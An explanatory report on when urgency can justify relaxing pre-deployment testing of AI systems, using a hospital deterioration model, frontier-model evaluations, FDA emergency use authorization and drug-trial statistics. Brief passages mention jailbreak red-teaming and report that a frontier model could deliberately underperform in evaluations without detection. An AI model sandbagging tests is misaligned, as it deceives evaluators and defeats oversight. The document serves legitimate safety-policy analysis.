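# When urgency justifies relaxing evaluation standards before deploying AI systems

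## What does it mean to relax AI testing because of an emergency?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI system before release to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. It can take months. In an emergency, waiting for the tests may harm people the system could help, but releasing it untested may harm others. Medical regulators faced this problem first. In a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant an emergency use authorization (EUA), which temporarily allows an unapproved medical product to be used, or an approved one to be used in an unapproved way. Hospitals, governments and AI companies now face the same problem with AI systems.

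Suppose a hospital is a few weeks into an outbreak and its wards are full. A software company offers it a model that uses vital signs and blood results to predict which patients will suddenly get worse in a way that puts them at risk of death or serious harm. The model did well on old records from other hospitals, but nobody has tried it on patients with the new disease, and a proper test might take longer than the outbreak lasts. The model could help nurses reach the right patients sooner, but its mistakes would send them to the wrong beds, and patients it wrongly rates as safe may get less attention than they would have had without it.

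Without the model, the hospital could still use a simple points system based on vital signs, such as the National Early Warning Score, as many wards already do. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* reports that AI models can outperform these scores, but the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra cost and complexity.

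### Testing a narrow tool

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages for developing and testing a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model is a narrow tool that does one job, and the tests check whether it does that job on the hospital's own patients. Developers first build the model and check it on records held back from training. The model then goes through a silent trial, running on real patients as they arrive while clinicians cannot see its predictions. Clinicians use the model only in the third stage, a study of its effect on care.

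Their own model shows why the middle stage is needed. It used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back images it scored 0.90 on the AUROC, a common measure of ranking ability where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the team ran it silently on new patients, with 523 kidneys between them, it flagged every kidney as obstructed and scored 0.50.

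The new patients were younger and more of their obstructions were on the right side, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored about 0.91 on a further group of patients. Testing on the original data could not have revealed this problem, because those images were all JPEGs.

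A model can also rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms. Positive predictive value, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, depends on how common the condition is. About 2% of US hospital inpatients deteriorate. Suppose a model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 ordinary admissions, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 14%. If the outbreak pushed the rate of deterioration to 20%, the same model would raise 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%. But this assumes that the model's error rates stay the same for the new disease, which nobody has checked.

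Hospitals have run into this kind of gap even without an emergency. Hundreds of them in the US used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that when researchers tested the tool on patients at a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

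The length of a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently in a children's hospital for six months and covered 1,052 admissions. At a deterioration rate of 2%, that many admissions would include about 21 patients who deteriorated, which is a small number for judging a model. Evidence accumulates faster during an outbreak because more patients arrive and more of them get worse.

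### Testing a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. It has no single job to test, so developers concentrate on how people could misuse it and whether it behaves as intended. Many developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and then test whether a new model has them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

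If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. Much of this testing is red-teaming. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes red-teaming from capability testing by how far testers act like a particular attacker. A common exercise is jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the effort required varies widely. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much work to jailbreak as the other for certain malicious requests. A test result is therefore more useful if it states how many hours experts needed to break the safeguards, not just whether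 the model passed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model covers tests of capability, safeguards and behaviour. OpenAI judged that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections, put the model through internal and external jailbreak tests, and simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to look for misbehaviour. It also found that the model, when pushed to do so, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, which makes a reassuring score on a capability test harder to trust, however much time the testers had.

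The remaining part is outside review, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into access to the model, information about it, and time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had some of each when it reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. It used API access and some information from the company, and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

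Such reviews depend on goodwill. A US order of June 2026 set up a 30-day window for government agencies to examine the most cyber-capable models before launch, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the government gained no power to block a launch. The Trump administration also asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but has since reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

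All of this testing happens before the public gets the model, but a model can cause harm even earlier. Thieves can steal it before its developer releases it, and staff can misuse it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes this point and concludes that testing before release is probably necessary but cannot be sufficient. Early harm is hardly a concern with the hospital's model, which harms no one until it is used, but for a frontier model, "before deployment" may have to mean before the company's own staff use it.

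### Five ways to relax the tests

An evaluation standard is the amount and kind of evidence required before anyone may use a system. A fast track is any route that lets a system into use with less evidence or testing time than the standard normally requires. In practice, the standard may be thin. Of the health AI records that *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* examined in detail, 5.5% reported validation at outside or multiple centres and 5.8% reported a randomized evaluation. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), so a hospital that skips one during an outbreak may be doing what many hospitals do outside emergencies. Frontier developers largely write their own standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that they work towards safety cases,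 which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but describes this as still an aspiration.

Whatever the standard is, there are five ways to relax it:

1. Accept weaker evidence.
2. Allow less time.
3. Postpone tests until after release.
4. Exempt a class of systems.
5. Narrow who may use the system.

Accepting weaker evidence means openly lowering the standard. The hospital could settle for the company's results on old records and drop its demand for a silent trial, and everyone involved would know what evidence was missing.

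Cutting the time for testing is harder to see from outside, because the list of tests can stay the same. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones, and that those with the least time often find only the obvious weaknesses. Shorter testing therefore makes it harder to rule out a false negative, a dangerous capability that the tests miss. No one can be sure beforehand how much time is enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a review that its planners expected to take two days but that took six. Longer testing also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model,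 leaving evaluators with results for a different version from the one released.

People also need time to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to interpret the findings before release. It warns that a few hours or days "signals a hurried approach to risk management".

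Postponing tests means still requiring the evidence, but at a later date. The hospital could start using the model on some wards now and compare them with the others. In medical regulation, collecting evidence about a product's harms and performance after it is in use is called post-market surveillance. A confirmatory study is one that a developer must complete after receiving early permission, to show that the expected benefit is real. Early permission can also have a sunset, which means it ends on a planned date or when a stated condition is met. Officials can also withdraw a single authorization before the emergency powers behind it end, which is called revocation.

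An exemption removes a requirement for a whole category, such as every model that hospitals use during the outbreak. A waiver is an official decision that a developer need not meet a named requirement in a particular case. In the EU, the requirement in question may be the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes both an exemption and a waiver. Developers would have to test new models for a minimum period before using them internally. Models below a set level of capability would be exempt, emergency or not, because they aren't dangerous enough to need the wait. The waiver would let an auditor release one named version of a model early in an emergency, only to respond to one specific incident, and a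 higher body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

Restricting who may use a system reduces the number of people at risk but adds no evidence about its safety. The hospital could limit the model to one ward, where a senior nurse checks every prediction. Frontier developers usually restrict use through staged access, releasing a system to a small, chosen group first and to others later. A developer can also restrict one version of a system for as long as it sees fit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. METR had already reviewed Mythos by then, so the restrictions were added to testing, whereas on a fast track they would replace some of it.

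### Three kinds of urgency

"We have no time to test" can mean different things. A hospital may mean that patients may die of a disease the model might help to treat. A defence ministry may mean that a rival state will field its own system first. A company may mean that testing would make it miss a launch date it has announced.

If the system would help with the emergency, relaxing its testing requires evidence about both the system and the alternatives. The hospital needs reason to think that this model would do more good than the points score its nurses already use, and soon enough to matter. The justification also lasts only as long as the outbreak.

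Rivalry between states has no obvious end date, and it also calls for a different argument. That argument must show that falling behind would do serious harm and, separately, that shorter testing would prevent it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes AI development among the United States and its adversaries as moving at breakneck pace, and gives this as a reason to build a better framework for safe military deployment.

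A commercial launch date is the easiest source of urgency to change, because the company chose it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that, as companies race to market, some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they depend on the companies' goodwill for any access. To justify shortening tests to meet a launch date, a company would have to show that delay would harm someone besides itself. Delay does sometimes harm customers who badly need a tool, but then the argument rests on their need rather than on the launch date.

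These three reasons for urgency often occur together. The company offering the hospital its model may sincerely want to help, may fear that a competitor will release one first, and may come from a country whose government wants to lead in medical AI. Only the patients' need is relevant to whether the hospital should use the model before testing is complete, and that need does not settle the question by itself, because the same patients could be harmed if the model is wrong. The central question is when the harm to people from waiting for the tests outweighs the harm to them or others from releasing the model without the tests.

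## When does waiting cost more than further testing is worth?

A short formula can help the hospital compare the harm from waiting with the harm from using the model before testing is complete. The formula needs seven quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the system works
- *b*, the benefit per week of a system that works
- *T*, the weeks of testing left
- *s*, the chance that testing catches a bad system
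- *h*, the harm per week of a bad system
- *D*, the weeks until someone notices the harm and stops the system
- *K*, any irreversible harm from a bad system

Benefit and harm must be measured in the same unit, such as the number of patients who avoid or suffer serious harm. Both are relative to what would happen without the system, so *b* counts a patient helped by the system only if nurses using their ordinary points score would have reached that patient too late.

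*K* covers harm that follows from release however quickly people react. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up its trained network) can't get them back. Patient deaths from a bad model are also irreversible, but they belong in *h* because their number grows with the time the model stays in use. *K* is an average, so a 1% chance of an outcome that harms 50,000 people counts as 500.

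### The rule and an example

A system that works brings its benefit *T* weeks earlier if the hospital deploys it now, so the expected gain is *p·b·T*. A bad system, which has probability 1 − *p*, does harm of *h·D* + *K*. Waiting doesn't avoid all of that harm, because the tests may miss the problem and the hospital would then suffer the same harm later. It avoids only the share that the tests catch. Deploying now is therefore better if:

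*p·b·T* > *s*·(1 − *p*)·(*h·D* + *K*)

Suppose that the model has an 80% chance of working and would help 10 patients a week across a group of hospitals. Testing would take another 8 weeks and would certainly catch a bad model, which would harm 30 patients a week. The gain from deploying now is 0.8 × 10 × 8 = 64 patients. The harm that waiting avoids depends on *D* and *K*:

| Weeks until a bad system is stopped (*D*) | Irreversible harm (*K*) | Gain from deploying now | Harm avoided by waiting | Better choice |
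|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64 | 12 | Deploy |
| 20 | 0 | 64 | 120 | Wait |
| 2 | 500 | 64 | 112 | Wait |

Urgency alone doesn't determine the answer, which changes across the three rows even though the patients need help equally badly in all of them. Greater urgency can also increase both the benefit and the harm of deploying early. In a deadlier outbreak, reaching the right patients sooner saves more lives, but overlooking patients also causes more deaths. If *b* and *h* both double and *K* is zero, the answer stays the same.

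Good monitoring can replace some testing. If a bad model would do no irreversible harm, deploying now is better as long as staff would stop it within about 10 weeks. A hospital that could stop it in 2 weeks should deploy even if the model had only a 43% chance of working, while one that needed 20 weeks should deploy only if the chance was at least 88%.

Monitoring does not reduce *K*, though. In the last row, even if staff stopped a bad model the moment it caused harm, waiting would still avoid 0.2 × 500 = 100 units of harm, which is more than the 64 gained by deploying. This is a reason to run the tests for irreversible harm first. Suppose that 2 of the 8 weeks were enough to find and fix whatever would cause irreversible harm, while finding and fixing ordinary faults took all 8. Releasing the system after 2 weeks would mean 16 units of lost benefit and 12 of ordinary harm. That total loss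 of 28 compares with 64 for waiting the full 8 weeks and 112 for releasing immediately.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that testing never rejects a good system. Suppose instead that it wrongly rejects 10% of them, and that the outbreak would last another 30 weeks after testing. That would add 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 × 30 = 24 patients to the expected loss from waiting. This wouldn't change any row of the table, but in a longer outbreak it could.

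It also assumes that testing stops on release. If the hospital kept testing while it used the model, it would discover a bad model after 8 weeks rather than the 20 weeks ward staff would take to notice. The expected harm would fall from 120 to 0.2 × 30 × 8 = 48, and deploying now would be better. But the hospital must still be able to run the tests once clinicians rely on the model, and be willing to switch it off if the results are bad.

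The rule favours early release when tests are weak, because the less likely they are to catch a problem, the less there is to gain by waiting for them. Take a system with a *K* of 5,000 and tests that catch only 5% of bad systems. With the other numbers as in the first row, waiting avoids about 51 units of harm, less than the 64 gained by deploying. But releasing the system at any time would be a mistake, since the expected harm is about 1,000 and the expected benefit of a full year of use is only 416. The rule only compares releasing now with releasing after the tests, so someone has to ask separately whether to release at all. This matters for a frontier model like GPT-6 Astra, which can hide its abilities in a test.

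The split between systems that work and bad systems is also crude. It suits a tool with a single job, but a frontier model can help most of its users while helping a few do serious harm. For such a model, *b* and *h* accrue at the same time, and testing is useful mainly for finding which safeguards to add.

### How strict should the test be?

So far the test has been fixed, and the only choice has been whether to wait for it. Researchers who study drug trials have also asked how strict the test should be. A Type I error means approving a drug that doesn't work, and a Type II error means rejecting one that does. By convention, trials are designed with a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease.

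In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the error rates that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best Type I error rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual limit.

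Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in an earlier version of this analysis, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* They scored the harm each error does to a patient from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, and they set this harm at 0.07 for every disease, using US data on harm from medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so they set that harm equal to the disease's severity under existing treatments. They estimated severity from deaths and years lived with disability, and got 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The trial can also do harm, because participants may be taking a useless drug and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everybody else.

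They then chose the trial size and the approval threshold together. For a given trial size, the best threshold is *d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*, where *d* is the average test score of an effective drug and an ineffective drug scores zero on average. *R* is the cost of rejecting an effective drug, weighted by the probability that the drug is effective, divided by the cost of approving an ineffective one, weighted by the probability that it is ineffective. If the weighted costs are equal, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two average scores. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is about 10 and *d* is about 2.8, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96.

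| Disease | Severity | Participants per arm | Chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 1,744 | 6.0% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Even for pancreatic cancer, a conventional trial with an 85% chance of detecting an effective drug would need 1,150 participants per arm, only about 12% more than the best trial. The severity of the disease justifies approving a drug on weaker results, but not skipping the trial.

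The figures depend heavily on *p*, which Montazerhodjat and Lo set at 50%. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of being effective, the best Type I error rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, so an ineffective drug would be more likely than not to win approval. A hospital that overestimated an AI tool's chance of being effective by the same 10 percentage points could set its standard far too low.

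In an epidemic, waiting does further harm because the disease spreads while researchers run the trial. In 2020 Shomesh Chaudhuri, Andrew Lo and colleagues applied the same approach to COVID-19. They assumed that each infected person would infect two others and that 0.1% of the population had the virus at the start. The best Type I error rate was then 7.1% for a treatment and 13.6% for a vaccine. When they assumed that each infected person would infect three others at first and 1.5 later, the rates rose to 14.4% and 26.4%.

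A lenient test makes more sense if a stricter one follows. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* calculates optimal error rates for a small pilot trial that precedes a full one. In one scenario, the pilot should let an ineffective treatment through 89% of the time. Yet testing for effectiveness in the pilot was still worthwhile in all nine scenarios with a pilot of at least 30 participants. For an AI tool, early permission could serve as the pilot, provided that the developer completes the confirmatory study.

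Lower standards may also change which products companies submit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) includes the company's incentives in a model of drug approval and puts the cost of a trial at $200 million. Suppose a company privately believes its drug is useless and cares only about expected profit. With a 2.5% chance of approval, the trial is worth paying for only if approval would bring in more than $8 billion. With a 27.9% chance, about $720 million is enough. The paper suggests that the FDA might consider looser thresholds for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less incentive to run trials of drugs they believe are useless. Lower standards for AI tools could likewise attract worse tools and reduce *p*, in which case officials who estimated *p* from earlier applicants would be too optimistic.

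These error rates don't apply directly to AI. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, an ineffective drug that is approved harms the whole patient population, and no monitoring stops the harm early, so the model may be too strict for a tool that staff can switch off within days. It also uses an average figure for side effects and has no equivalent of a large *K*, so it would be far too lenient for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

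### The case against lower standards in a pandemic

In April 2020 the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Science* against relaxing research standards because of COVID-19. According to Simmons (2020), in *COVID-19 Treatments*, they accepted that a crisis creates exceptional threats to health, but denied that it makes a drug's effects any easier to evaluate. Doctors who act on a bad study may give patients something useless or harmful. London and Kimmelman therefore held that urgency and scarcity increase the duty to do research well.

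*Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) lists the five conditions that London and Kimmelman set for research. A trial should address an important gap in the evidence and have a rigorous design. Researchers should analyse it as they planned in advance and report it completely and promptly. The trial should also have a credible chance of finishing while its results can still affect decisions.

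Many people hoped that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, would treat COVID-19. Contagion's *COVID-19 Is No Time to Sacrifice Research Integrity* (2020) cites a count of 18 registered trials in North America alone, which planned to enrol more than 75,000 patients. These trials tested nearly the same idea and competed for participants. Running so many also made a false positive more likely. If a drug is useless and each of 18 independent trials has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. A hospital considering an AI tool because of one favourable study should therefore ask how many other studies there were.

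The rule supports much of this argument. The number of deaths doesn't affect whether a drug or a model works, so it cannot raise *p*. A poor study uses some of the available weeks and still leaves *s* low. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, describes the opposite reasoning as "something must be done urgently, this is something". In *The resilience of public science and effectiveness of policy handling*, Whitty (2024) writes that using chloroquine, a closely related malaria drug, without waiting for the evidence may well have caused deaths around the world.

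London and Kimmelman also identify a harm that the rule omits. They asked doctors to avoid using unproven drugs outside trials if this might interfere with recruitment. Once patients can get a drug outside a trial, fewer of them may agree to join one in which they might not receive it, and everybody waits longer to find out whether it works. Early use of an AI tool can cause the same problem. If every ward in a hospital adopts the deterioration model at once, no ward is left for comparison, which rules out the parallel testing that could have made early deployment acceptable.

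Better organisation can shorten the wait instead. London and Kimmelman recommended master protocols, which test several treatments side by side within one statistical framework. The British RECOVERY trial evaluated 14 treatments in its first two years, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. In simulated epidemics, *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic* found that Bayesian designs that check the results repeatedly needed fewer patients and reached a conclusion sooner, on average, than equivalent conventional designs. If a hospital can cut *T* from 8 weeks to 3 without weakening the test, the gain from immediate deployment falls from 64 to 24. Before asking for an exemption, a developer should have to explain why it can't make the test faster.

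But the argument doesn't show that everyone must always wait for the tests. In the first row of the table, waiting does more harm than good even though the test is perfect. London and Kimmelman's condition about finishing in time allows for some of this, and they acknowledge that it is in tension with the need for speed. If a trial would end after the outbreak does, waiting for it amounts to refusing the treatment. The hospital then has to weigh the model's whole expected harm against its benefit for the rest of the outbreak, without a test result to guide the decision.

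Good evidence does not have to be statistically significant either. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, studied how doctors should use results from small trials. The usual practice is to keep standard care unless a new treatment passes a significance test. They found that choosing whichever treatment had the better average outcome in the trial came much closer to the best possible results for patients. This is compatible with London and Kimmelman's warning, which was about small studies without a control group. A hospital short of time would do better to run a small, fair comparison between the AI model and the points score than to collect many success stories.

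Solbakk and colleagues go further than London and Kimmelman and reject any shortcut in standards of evidence or ethics. They were writing about studies that deliberately infect volunteers, where society's interests conflict with the participants', and they hold that the participants' interests must come first. This is an objection to how the rule adds up benefits and harms. Helping 64 people doesn't obviously excuse harming 12 others who never agreed to the risk. Adding up is easier to defend in the hospital, where the same group of patients stands to gain or lose. With a frontier model, the benefits may go to its users and the harm to people who have never heard of it.

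### What if nobody knows *p* or *K*?

For a frontier model, some of the numbers this rule requires may be little more than guesses. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where engineers can assign probabilities to a limited set of accidents. He argues that well-grounded estimates of how much AI helps with biological weapons may be impossible to get until dangerous systems exist, when the risk may already be significant. Karnofsky, who disclosed financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, concluded that companies should adopt imperfect risk-management practices early and keep revising them, which supports releasing safety policies early but not releasing models early.

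Some dangerous systems now exist, such as GPT-6 Astra with its hacking ability, so developers can measure some of these abilities directly. But *K* depends on how often people would get past the safeguards and how much damage they would do, and both are still hard to estimate.

Solbakk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under strict uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and under ignorance, they don't know all the outcomes. The rule as written requires knowing both the outcomes and their probabilities. A narrow hospital tool comes fairly close to meeting that requirement after a silent trial, but a new frontier model does not.

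One reply is that a decision-maker may need only upper and lower bounds. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) describes how the economist Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari calculated bounds on the spread of COVID-19 when most people had never been tested. They made only weak assumptions, such as that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people, and found that between 0.4% and 52.5% of people in Illinois had been infected in April 2020. That range is very wide, but it also implied that no more than 3.3% of infected people had died.

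Bounds can be enough to settle a decision about deploying an AI system. If *D* is 2 weeks in the earlier example, and we know only that *p* is between 0.6 and 0.9 and *K* is at most 50, then in the worst case deploying now gains 48 and waiting avoids 44. Deploying is therefore better throughout the range, and nobody needs a more exact figure. It also helps to work out where the answer changes. If *p* is 0.8, waiting becomes better once *K* exceeds 260, and experts who can't agree on a value for *K* may still agree on whether it is above 260.

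If *K* could be anything up to 500, the bounds no longer show which option is better. Deploying could turn out better than waiting by as much as 66 or worse by as much as 176. Manski prefers the minimax-regret criterion, which is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. That shortfall is 66 for waiting and 176 for deploying, so the choice is to wait.

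Manski also recommends randomly assigning people or places to different policies and adjusting the share assigned to each as evidence comes in. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the number of wards, using the system in about 27% of them would cut the largest possible shortfall from 66 to 48. Choosing those wards at random would also provide the fair comparison that London and Kimmelman want.

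A limited release works less well for a frontier model, because the irreversible harm may not shrink with the number of users. One thief with a copy of the weights, or one attacker with access, could be enough to cause it. The developer's choice of customers therefore matters more than their number, since giving the model to a tenth of them reduces *K* only if that tenth is less likely to misuse it or lose control of it.

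Bounds also need supporting reasons. A team can justify a limit on *K* for a hospital model by pointing out that it only ranks patients and that nurses can go back to the points score the same day. If a developer can't set a credible upper limit on *K*, it can't show that any finite benefit from early release outweighs *K*. Finishing the tests won't justify release either, unless they can supply a limit.

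## What must be shown before an emergency authorization is granted?

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code, sets out the procedure for granting an EUA. It allows the health secretary to grant EUAs for drugs, vaccines and devices, and the secretary has delegated this power to the FDA. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a device, so the hospital's deterioration model could in principle go through the same procedure.

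### From the emergency to the request

An official must first find that a threat exists. The homeland security secretary can find a risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, and the defence secretary can find a similar risk to US forces. The health secretary can find a public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that affects national security or the health of Americans abroad. A "material threat" identified through a separate legal process is a fourth ground. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page records that in August 2025 the health secretary relied on such a potential to allow emergency drugs for animals infested with New World screwworm, a parasitic fly larva.

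The health secretary then issues an EUA declaration, a formal finding that circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a certain kind of product. The secretary issued four for COVID-19 in early 2020, covering diagnostic tests, respirators, other medical devices, and drugs and biological products. An EUA declaration doesn't depend on the declaration of a public health emergency, so one can continue after the other ends.

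Next, a developer asks the FDA to authorize its product. Sherkow (2022), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and the Public Health*, says the agency supplied templates for the paperwork during the pandemic and discussed with vaccine developers what evidence they could realistically collect. According to *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), the FDA also issued "umbrella" authorizations for whole categories of tests and protective equipment, which let products onto the market before the agency had evaluated them individually.

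### The criteria

The FDA may authorize a product only if it concludes that:

1. The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
2. It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that condition.
3. It is reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

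The FDA judges effectiveness, benefits and risks on all the scientific evidence it has, including controlled trials if there are any. Its guidance also allows animal and laboratory studies as evidence. Under the guidance, an approved alternative drug counts as unavailable if there isn't enough of it, and it may be inadequate if some of the affected patients can't safely take it. The FDA can refuse to authorize a product even if the product meets all four criteria.

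Ordinary drug approval requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and adequate safety tests by every reasonably applicable method. This usually means several phases of clinical trials, which Sherkow says take an average of about 65 months for vaccines and 85 months for drugs. At 7,000 COVID-19 deaths a day, he calculates, 13.7 million people would have died during a vaccine trial of average length. The calculation assumes that a vaccine would have prevented every death and that nobody could run the trial faster. But Pfizer enrolled more than 40,000 people in a trial and had its emergency use authorization (EUA) by December 2020. The EUA allowed the FDA to act on about two months of safety data, but it did not replace the trial.

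The gap between emergency and ordinary standards is often smaller for devices than for drugs. More than 90% of the devices the FDA reviews reach the market because their developers show that they resemble a device already on sale. An EUA for an AI tool may therefore relax a standard that was already much less demanding than the one for drugs.

None of the criteria concerns how long the missing tests would take, so they address whether a product is worth releasing at all, but not whether releasing it now is better than testing it first. Suppose the hospital's model has only a 25% chance of working, the outbreak will last 30 weeks, and staff would stop a bad model within 2 weeks. Using the earlier figures of 10 patients helped or 30 harmed per week, releasing the model now would help an expected 75 patients and harm an expected 45, so the benefits outweigh the risks. But if 8 weeks of testing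 would certainly catch a bad model, waiting would avoid all of the expected harm and reduce the expected number of patients helped by only 20. The FDA could use its discretion to wait, but the criteria would let it authorize the model immediately.

The requirement about alternatives also fits the hospital poorly. Its nurses can work out their points score on paper, so the score may never have needed FDA approval. It might then not count as an approved alternative, even though the model has to perform better than it.

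### Conditions, fact sheets and revocation

If the FDA grants the request, it sends the developer a letter that defines the authorized use and sets conditions. For an unapproved product, the agency must, as far as practicable, set conditions for reporting harmful events and for the manufacturer's record-keeping. It must also make sure that clinicians and patients know what they are using, which it does through fact sheets. These state that the product has only an emergency authorization, describe its benefits and risks and how much about them is unknown, and list the alternatives. Patients must also be told that they can refuse the product.

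The FDA can choose whether to impose other conditions. It may limit who can distribute, administer or receive the product, and it may require the collection and analysis of data on safety and effectiveness. If the product is already approved for another use, the FDA can also choose whether to require reporting of harmful events. Under the U.S. Code, use under an EUA does not count as a clinical investigation. Clinicians could therefore give a product to thousands of patients without anyone being required to find out whether it works.

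An authorization lasts until the EUA declaration ends or the FDA revokes it. The FDA must review each authorization periodically. It can revise or revoke an authorization if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health or safety requires it for some other reason. Patients who have already started on an unapproved product can continue if their doctor finds this necessary.

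Until 2013, an EUA declaration also expired after one year unless the health secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit, so authorizations no longer end if the secretary does nothing. Once an authorization has been in effect for more than a year, the secretary must now explain to the developer in writing what stands in the way of ordinary approval and what each of them must do about it. For an AI fast track, a fixed expiry date would force officials to review the evidence again before extending a permission.

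### Anthrax and liability

The EUA dates from the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Officials wanted treatments and vaccines ready for biological and chemical attacks, but researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to such weapons to see whether a treatment worked. Congress created the emergency power for military use in November 2003. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to domestic and public health emergencies and provided for $5.6 billion to buy and stockpile countermeasures.

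This history helps explain why the law accepts such limited evidence. Before an anthrax attack, there are no patients to enroll in a trial. A pandemic produces many, so the original reason for doing without a trial mostly disappears. It also mostly disappears for the hospital's model, which can run silently on every patient who arrives.

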